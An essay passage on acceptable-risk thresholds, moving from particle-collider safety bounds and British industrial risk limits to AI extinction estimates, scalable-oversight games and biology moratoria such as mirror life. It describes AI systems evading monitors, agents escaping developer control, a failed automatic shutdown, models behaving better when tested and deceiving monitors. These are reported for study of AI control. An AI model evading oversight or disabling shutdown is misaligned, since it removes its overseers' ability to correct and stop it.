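Kent objects to what the physicists concluded from these figures. A bound is the largest risk that the observations allow, and the true risk may be zero. But people who rely on the bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is that high. Multiplying 2×10⁻⁸ by the 6 billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths, and Busza's weakest bound gives 60,000. Kent argues that the collider would never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through radiation. On the usual assumption that people are averse to risk, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

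Both groups also misread their own results. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years, each with a permitted risk of 1 in 50 million, so their bound allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The Moon's survival is weak evidence against a risk as high as the bounds derived from it. At that risk, cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet on average during the Moon's lifetime, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. To rule out a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number of dangerous strangelets must be three, which makes each bound three times higher.

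Busza and colleagues originally described some of their bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that description after Kent's criticism and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. As Kent understands it, the US government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the original version.

To find a better limit, Kent started from British policy on radioactive waste. For accidents that might kill about five people, the National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year. Killing 6 billion people is 1.2 billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be 1.2 billion times lower, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. That figure counts only people alive at the time. If the people who might live over the next billion years count equally, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

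Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, discussed a more lenient standard called the asteroid test. An asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million to a billion years, and under this test an experiment is acceptable if its risk is smaller than that. Kent replies that an industry killing 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. He is more sympathetic to the complaint that his limit ignores the benefits of research. He says the benefits might justify a risk, but then the physicists should have argued that instead of calling the risk negligible.

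### When the argument itself may be wrong

It is doubtful that any scientific argument could show that a risk is as small as 10⁻¹⁵. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

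P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The chance of catastrophe is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility of error in the report, so it would be almost the same if the report had claimed one in a trillion.

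A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. An argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. American bomb designers made a modelling error before the Castle Bravo test in 1954 when they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. It reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they predicted.

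An unknown error in a moderate estimate could mean that the risk is lower than claimed as easily as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. No argument is ever certain, which could make the standard impossible to meet, but Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the problem, because both would have to be wrong. With the same figures as before, it would take four independent arguments to reach Kent's 10⁻¹⁵. The collider had two, and they were not fully independent, because the argument from the Moon borrowed some of its assumptions from the theory. Kent's limit is a fair measure of how bad extinction would be, but probably no real project could show that it meets the limit.

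### Limits in industry

Regulators of dangerous industries set limits that engineers can check. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit for American nuclear reactors of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year for each reactor. If all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were at that limit, one core would be damaged about every 23 years on average. Regulators can accept this because a reactor has further barriers to hold back the radiation, and because a society can survive a nuclear accident.

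The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It devised these limits for nuclear power and later extended them to other industries. For workers, who have some choice about the danger and are paid for it, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

Between the two levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They have to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a chlorine plant has a 1 in 400,000 chance per year of a deadly leak, and a £5,000 gas alarm would halve that chance. The company must fit the alarm, even though the plant already meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

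ALARP would be very demanding for AI. A measure that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save about 8,200 expected lives. If a society spends up to £2 million to prevent one death, the measure would be worth £16 billion. A company whose risk was well below a fixed limit could therefore still have to pay for more safety research or accept a delay.

The HSE also regards a risk of more than 1 in 5,000 per year as intolerable for a single accident that would kill 50 or more people. Using Kent's method to scale this limit to 8.2 billion deaths gives about 10⁻¹² per year, more than a thousand times as lenient as Kent's limit. The difference is partly because the HSE's figure is the threshold for intolerable risk, whereas Kent started from a level that operators should aim for. Neither regulator had human extinction in mind, so the scaled figures show only that a consistent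 limit would be extremely low.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to do the kind of calculation Compton described. He and three students define the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark puts it at 90% for a highly advanced AI. He expects that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it, governments would have the political will for global safety rules. Later accounts misquote Compton's own number. Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000, which is ten times the figure Buck wrote, and The Guardian gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure.

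The calculation concerns scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues treat it as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker system, and a Houdini that tries to defeat the supervision. Each player has an Elo score, the rating used in chess. If the scores are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

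To see how these scores change as models improve, the researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model hid in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company. They compared each model's score in a game with its general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

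Supervision can also proceed in steps, with each model, once trusted, supervising a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In a game where a Guard is 400 points better than a Houdini of equal general ability, a Guard supervising a Houdini that is 400 points more capable wins half the time, because the two advantages cancel out. If a model halfway between them is added as a supervisor, the Guard is 200 points ahead at each of two steps and wins each with a probability of 76%, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps the figure drops to 56%, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the better odds at each step.

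For an AI 400 points more capable than its first supervisor, the model predicts that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate result is poor, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but the paper does not present that figure as an estimate for real systems and leaves realistic tests to future work.

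Several assumptions raise the figure. The researchers told every Houdini to work against its supervisor, so the result is the chance of escape if the AI is hostile. If the chance of hostility were 20%, a 90% failure rate would mean an 18% chance of escape. The Guard is also the only safeguard in the games, and a real escape need not be permanent, as the recovery from the July attack on Hugging Face showed. Another assumption lowers the figure. In Backdoor Code, the Guard wins by flagging the problem, but when OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent on the internet in September 2026, the automatic shutdown failed. The games are a good reason not to rely on weaker models as the only supervisors, but they provide little evidence of how likely a real loss of control is.

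The same paper adds a measure that is useful whatever the true value. If each new round of oversight has a probability p of failing for good, and a round takes place every τ months, the time until there is a 50% chance of having lost control is:

τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If each round carries a 1% risk, this "control half-life" is just under six years with monthly rounds and about 17 years with quarterly ones. Slowing down therefore lengthens the half-life even if no round becomes safer, provided the danger comes from each new model and not from how long people run it.

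### What experts estimate

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and, in a post on X, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly supported Coxon and gave his estimate of the chance of extinction. Many people learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely make such estimates, which they call "p(doom)".

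The estimates differ partly because people mean different things by doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) avoids this problem. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years.

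| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Doom |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Doom |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | More than 10% of people dying by 2100 |
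| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 2% | More than 10% of people dying by 2100 |

Yann LeCun gives no number but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In a 2022 survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

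Ord and colleagues' formula also applies to very high estimates. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of doom is flawed, and the chance of doom in that case is 10%, the overall figure is 91%. Nobody has the near-certainty about the argument for doom that an estimate as high as 99.99% requires.

Even the lowest of the panel's answers is high by industrial standards. If progress is slow, the median estimate is a 0.08% chance of the catastrophe by 2030, or roughly 1 in 5,600 per year. A person with a one in ten chance of dying in it would face a risk of 1 in 56,000 per year. That falls between the HSE's two levels, so it would be tolerable if developers had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. But the HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 per year, about the same as the 1 in 5,600 chance of this catastrophe,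 which would kill at least 800 million. Limits on individual risk therefore miss most of what is wrong with a global catastrophe. If progress is rapid, the chance by 2030 rises to 1%, and the individual risk becomes unacceptable too.

### Proposed limits for AI

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, researchers in AI governance, argued in 2024 that AI companies should state how much risk is too much. They considered such risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply reliably than capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. They therefore advised companies to set a risk threshold first, work out capability thresholds from it, and use the capability thresholds for most decisions.

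Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps someone cause a pandemic. If it believes there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody will try, it can accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attempt succeeds. The company would then look for a test score that indicates when a model makes success that likely. Starting from a risk threshold lets critics challenge the reasoning, for example by disputing the 1 in 100 estimate. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies mostly use capability thresholds without tying them to a likelihood of harm, which makes the safeguards harder to justify.

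Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has asked companies to prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million. He compares this with the requirements for nuclear reactors, but his limit is 10,000 times stricter than the American limit on core damage. A stricter limit makes sense if losing control of AI would be far worse than a damaged core. If losing control killed everyone, Russell's limit would still allow 82 expected deaths per year. Kent's limit is ten million times lower. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, would perhaps accept a risk of up to 2% if AI could answer humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that this amounts to about 160 million expected deaths.

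These limits are so far apart mainly because Kent ignores benefits and Aaronson assumes enormous ones. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. The same passenger might accept a 1% risk of dying in an operation that cures a fatal disease.

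Suppose that getting advanced AI a year earlier would prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million annual deaths. If we count only people now alive and weigh every death equally, that benefit would justify an extra extinction risk of up to about 1 in 1,300. Giving future generations even a little weight would sharply lower the acceptable risk. Industrial regulators restrict such trade-offs. The HSE treats a risk above its upper level as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. The public has no more choice about AI risk than about the risk of living near a chemical plant.

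A limit also has to specify whether it applies to each model or to all models together. If the world accepts a total risk of one in a million per year and companies train 20 frontier models in that time, each model's equal share is one in 20 million. A company that applies the whole limit to each of its models would exceed its share without breaking its own rule. No single company can sensibly set such a limit, which is one reason Koessler and her co-authors thought regulators should eventually do it.

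### The lack of theory and failure data

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can calculate the risk from AI to compare with them. AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed method for estimating extinction risk, that the theory of intelligence is much weaker than nuclear physics, and that nobody has dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. The bomb designers could calculate how fast hot air loses energy. The collider physicists could look at the Moon, where similar collisions had occurred naturally for billions of years, but superhuman AI has no natural precedent.

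Experience alone cannot show that the risk from AI is below the limits people propose. If something works n times in a row, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the annual risk is below Russell's limit of one in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million years without a failure. Each new model also differs from the last, and a model may behave better when it is being tested. Any claim to meet such a limit must therefore rest on an argument, and the chance of a mistake in that argument would normally be much larger than one in 100 million.

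Supporters of restraint reply that this ignorance is a reason to wait. AI Impacts looked at three cases in which experts could not agree on the size of a risk: early genetic engineering, sending messages to extraterrestrials, and frontier AI. In each case, some scientists called for a moratorium.

The reply is stronger than it first appears, because a regulator does not need an exact estimate of the risk. If the next generation of AI carries either no risk of catastrophe, as the sceptics believe, or a 1% risk, as the worried experts believe, then the overall risk is below one in a million only if the chance that the worried experts are right is below 1 in 10,000. The regulator would have to be more than 99.99% sure that Hinton, Hubinger and many others are wrong. Nothing in the evidence from 2026 supports that much confidence, or even the 99.9% needed if the worried experts' figure is 0.1%.

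The same arithmetic could stop almost any project to which somebody attached a 1% risk, so the argument works only if the people giving the estimate are credible. No reputable physicist defended a 1% chance of disaster at Brookhaven. With AI, some of the people who give such estimates are building the technology, and agents have already evaded their developers' control on a small scale. The argument is also much weaker for models like those already in use. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

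But waiting does not by itself produce a theory or data. A limit so strict that no foreseeable evidence could meet it amounts to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. Aviation regulators can demand a risk of one in a billion because engineers can test the parts of a plane separately and combine the results. Kent thought more research before the Brookhaven experiments could have lowered the bounds on the risk considerably. For AI, the research would have to create methods of measurement that do not yet exist.

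A company can collect some of the data itself. It can test the emergency shutdown of its training runs, and 3,000 successes in a row would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. It can also hide simulated attacks among its agents' activities and count how many the monitors miss. Engineers could put these figures into a fault tree, as they would for a chlorine tank. The hardest part would be estimating how often the safeguards fail together, because an agent that can deceive the monitors might also be able to disable the shutdown.

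## Pauses, bans and moratoria, and how they worked in biology

Physicists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven went ahead because they concluded from calculations that the danger was negligible. Biologists have sometimes lacked such calculations and stopped work until they knew more. Pauses, bans and moratoria differ in what work they stop, how long they last, and what ends them.

| Form | What stops | How long it lasts | What ends it |
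|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A named activity | Indefinitely | A decision to repeal it |
| Moratorium | A named activity | Until people meet a stated condition | New evidence or new rules |
| Pause | A named activity | A set period, such as six months | The calendar |
| Staged progress under containment | Any step that lacks the required safeguards | Until the safeguards are in place | Evidence that they are unnecessary |
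| Pacing | Nothing, but work goes more slowly | While safety work lags behind | Safety work catching up |

People use the words "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" loosely. In 2014 the US government announced a "pause" in funding for some virus research, but this was a moratorium because it had no end date and was to last until new review rules were in place. The difference matters because a pause ends on a set date even if nobody has learned anything, while a moratorium becomes a ban if nobody can meet its condition. Each form can apply to the work itself or only to funding for it, and a rule about public money does not stop people who have other funds.

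### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus, SV40, into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can cause tumours in hamsters, and other scientists feared that bacteria carrying its genes might spread cancer among people. Berg put off the experiment. A year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simple way to put recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, into bacteria, and many laboratories would soon be able to do the same.

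*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, published an open letter asking scientists to hold off until they understood the hazards better. The letter named the experiments that worried the committee most, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The moratorium had no legal force, but scientists generally kept to it.

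In February 1975, 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium and let research resume in stages, under containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned their recommendations into rules in 1976.

Those rules combined physical and biological barriers. Laboratories ranged from P1, an ordinary room where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and filtered air. Scientists could also use weakened bacteria. In one important grade, no more than one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed stronger barriers, but a researcher could partly substitute one kind of barrier for the other. Copying primate DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory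 with an even more thoroughly tested strain. The rules prohibited a few experiments altogether.

The moratorium delayed the affected work by less than a year, but the containment rules hindered research further. In 1978 Harvard biologists who wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to go to Porton Down, a military research site in England, to find a suitable P4 laboratory. Genentech beat them that year with a gene that chemists had assembled from scratch, which the rules restricted less. NIH began loosening the rules soon afterwards, as experiments found no sign of the feared dangers, and recombinant DNA is now a routine tool. Scientists showed that they could pause research and resume it, but nobody can identify a disaster that the pause prevented.

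### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, often to learn how it might evolve or to prepare vaccines. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014, accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories renewed concern about the research. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists already doing them to stop.

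The order halted 21 projects, although NIH later exempted ten. Some of the others stayed on hold for three years. In December 2017 the government lifted the moratorium and began reviewing proposals case by case, weighing the possible benefits against the chance of a pandemic. Privately funded laboratories and laboratories abroad had been free to continue throughout.

Covid revived the dispute because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and asked for a new policy within months. The deadline passed without one, which frustrated critics of the research (Reason, 2025). The suspensions also reached well beyond pandemic viruses. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills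 more than a million people a year, but it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

Under a policy finally issued in July 2026, the United States Government (2026) refuses to fund research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines, or recreating an extinct one. If an experiment only might have such a result, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work falls into either class, and those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded research, and the government says such a ban would need a new law. It also mostly exempts work done purely on computers, including the design of new pathogens, until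 someone proposes to make one.

Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, whereas this one covers work with any biological agent if the result would be dangerous enough. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the official summary, calls it a "single, clear standard". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to deter infectious-disease research in general. Whatever the purpose, a vague rule with a five-year penalty gives scientists good reason to avoid even permitted work. The American Society for Microbiology also objects, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight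 of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibition.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

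Biologists were once enthusiastic about mirror life. Lean, Vincent and colleagues recall in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) that George Church promoted it in *Regenesis*, a book he wrote with Ed Regis, as a separate biology that could not interfere with natural life. Mirror bacteria, which no virus could infect, might make drugs in vats. But in December 2024 Church joined Katarzyna Adamala and 36 other researchers in publishing *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of almost 300 pages. Adamala, who had been working towards mirror cells herself, told *Scientific American* in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the same properties that had attracted researchers now terrified them.

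The researchers argued that immune systems might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, because they recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. Unlike a virus, a bacterium does not have to fit particular molecules on its host's cells, so one mirror species might infect people, animals and plants. They also argued that the viruses and amoebae that keep natural bacteria in check would not recognise a mirror bacterium. They concluded that the environment contains enough nutrients it could use, although many of them had expected it to starve outside the laboratory.

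If mirror bacteria became established in soil and water, nobody could retrieve them. People could release mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria, but according to the technical report, quoted by Hanks, there is "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". The harm would therefore be systemic and uncontrollable as well as irreversible. Michael Kay, one of the scientists, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that they lacked the information to estimate its likelihood definitively.

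They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. According to Lean and colleagues, they also want governments to monitor the ingredients and prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome. They would still allow individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could be used in longer-lasting medicines.

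The response to mirror life was quick for a danger at least a decade away. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists much of it. The UK's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025, and Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations that September. In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and an American nonprofit jointly called for international safeguards, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a briefing in March. The US policy of July 2026 then barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Agreement is wide, but there is very little law. In Think Global Health, some of the original group warn that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology existed.

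### Scientists who think the limits go too far

The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones, and compared the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. A more detailed case comes from Japan. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia at which Yoshihiro Shimizu and others discussed the proposed limits. Shimizu developed the PURE system, a mixture of purified molecules that makes proteins outside a cell. A self-copying mirror version would be a large step towards mirror life.

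Shimizu argued that science is valuable partly because nobody can predict where it leads, and that work towards mirror life should go ahead if containment can guarantee safety. The evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa explained that escaped mirror bacteria might die out because they could not gain new abilities by taking up genes from other species, as natural bacteria often do. A mirror bacterium built without the ability to make a nutrient such as biotin would probably die out before it evolved that ability. At one of the meetings, most participants saw no problem in creating mirror cells as long as they were fragile and controllable.

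In effect they preferred staged progress under containment to a moratorium. Furusawa's argument supports that choice for cells that scientists have deliberately weakened, but not for a hardy species, such as the mirror image of a bacterium that makes its own food from sunlight, carbon dioxide and minerals. Daisuke Kiga, who would permit fragile mirror cells, accepted that someone might upgrade them. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, add that each accepted step makes the next one look less radical. The audience also had an interest in the outcome, since many of them build artificial cells, and most resisted a "red line" when they imagined it restricting their own research.

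Some participants wanted experiments to show that mirror life is dangerous before anyone restricts it. The British meeting had noted that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life was created, which the restriction is meant to prevent. Part of the question can still be answered with tests that need no living mirror cell, such as Kiga's suggestion of testing whether mirror molecules evade the immune system.

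### One scientist and the germline

Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2015, with Berg's help, scientists, ethicists and lawyers held an Asilomar-style meeting on it. An international summit later that year called it irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the work from the public until then. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The norm survived, in that no wave of edited babies followed, but it could survive the breach only because the harm was confined to a few children and perhaps their descendants. A single release of mirror bacteria might do so much harm that enforcing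 a norm afterwards would be pointless.

### The calls to stop AI

On March 22, 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) applied this approach to AI. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark.

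No pause followed, and Ai Hasegawa, an artist who spoke at one of the Japanese symposia, pointed out that development intensified instead. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. People who led the research that Berg's letter sought to halt, including Cohen and Boyer, had signed it. A few people in the AI industry signed the AI letter, including the head of Stability AI and several researchers at DeepMind, but the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

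The letter gave human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples of technologies that society had already paused. These precedents are mixed, since He Jiankui had broken the norm against germline editing in 2018 and the US moratorium on gain-of-function funding had ended in 2017. Human cloning is a better example. Participants at one of the Japanese meetings called it a rare case of an international ban that has held, and noted that cloning had offered few benefits to set against the ethical objections.

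In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Strictly, the proposal is a moratorium, because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. Nobody has specified how to measure the consensus or the buy-in, so supporters could disagree about when the conditions had been met.

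### Experts who write their own rules

Critics object that the Asilomar model lets the people who develop a technology, and may profit from it, decide how to regulate it. The organisers of the 1975 meeting limited discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg thought the meeting succeeded because of that narrow focus. The scientists counted avoiding strict government regulation as part of the success. Blue and Hogan side with the scholar Ben Hurlbut, who argues that the model "gets democracy wrong" because the public should help decide what a technology is for.

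In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents from outside the field. After months of hearings, the board let the work resume with a few safeguards beyond those of NIH. The residents reached almost the same answer as the experts, which suggests that the scientists' rules were reasonable and that outsiders could have taken part from the start.

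The charge of self-interest is less convincing against the scientists who warned about mirror life, because several of them argued against research they had hoped to do. At the Japanese symposium, the social scientist Koichi Mikami objected instead that citizens have a stake in the decision, and that it is irresponsible for scientists to call for regulation without working out how to make it happen.

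The Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar in 2017 that produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan see the principles and the 2023 letter as parts of a process that strengthens industry's control over AI rules. The letter seems to contradict this, since it says that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions and calls for new regulators, audits and liability for harm. Their criticism applies better to the letter's plan for the pause, which left the safety protocols to AI labs and independent experts, whereas the 2025 statement gives the public a veto.

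### How AI differs from the biological cases

Most of the laboratories that were ready to use recombinant DNA in 1975 depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money. AI companies raise their own money, so a funding rule like the American one of 2026 would have little effect on them. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of developers, since only a few companies build the most capable AI models, probably fewer than the number of laboratories that were ready to use recombinant DNA in 1975.

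AI developers also have far more to lose from a pause than biologists did in 1974. There was no genetic engineering industry then, and Berg's colleagues gave up some months of research. Frontier AI companies already have paying customers and enormous investments to recover. In 2000, scientists, lawyers and ethicists met to reconsider Asilomar and concluded that its model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

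The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that mirror bacteria should be easier to control than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has made them yet and the risks clearly outweigh the benefits. Superintelligence has not been built either, which makes the 2025 statement a closer parallel to the mirror-life warning than the 2023 letter was. The second reason applies less clearly to superintelligence. Chemists can get much of what they wanted from mirror bacteria by using mirror molecules. The Future of Life Institute similarly hopes that AI tools can deliver much of what people want without superintelligence, but those who expect superintelligence to cure ageing would not accept AI tools as a substitute.

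AI development is in some ways easier to detect than biological research. A large data centre takes up acres of land and uses as much electricity as a town, whereas He Jiankui needed only a laboratory and a clinic. But inspectors outside the building cannot tell whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers. Biologists usually describe their planned experiments in grant applications and publish the results, while AI companies keep many of their methods secret. Even the companies may not know everything, as OpenAI's leaders discovered in July 2026.

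The dangerous step is also harder to identify in AI. Berg's committee could name the experiments it wanted scientists to put off. With mirror life, the last step is clear, because a mirror cell either reproduces or it doesn't, but Mikami warned that it is difficult to draw a line through the technologies that lead there. Kiga proposed controlling the synthesis of the particular mirror genes that would turn a fragile cell into a dangerous one. AI developers know of no equivalent component to control. Capabilities grow from one model to the next, and the training that makes a model better at repairing software also makes it better at breaking into it. The 2023 letter set its limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but included no way to measure power.

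## The thresholds now used for AI

Most AI rules written since the 2023 letter specify something measurable, but rarely a probability of harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to say at what point the risks from their models would become intolerable. Jackson and colleagues observe that those commitments, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 all call for assessments of the gravest risks but largely don't specify how to do them. Researchers can describe in detail how a terrorist might use a model, but they have few ways to estimate how likely that is.

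Lawmakers and companies use stand-ins for risk. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used in training, and a capability threshold on what a model can do. Some laws instead specify the harm itself, such as a number of deaths. All three are easier to apply than a probability of harm, but they can be poor guides to the danger.

### Compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. Engineers estimate the total by allowing six operations for each adjustable number in the model and each word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion fragments of text needs:

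6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

That is just under the line, and a model twice the size would be well over it.

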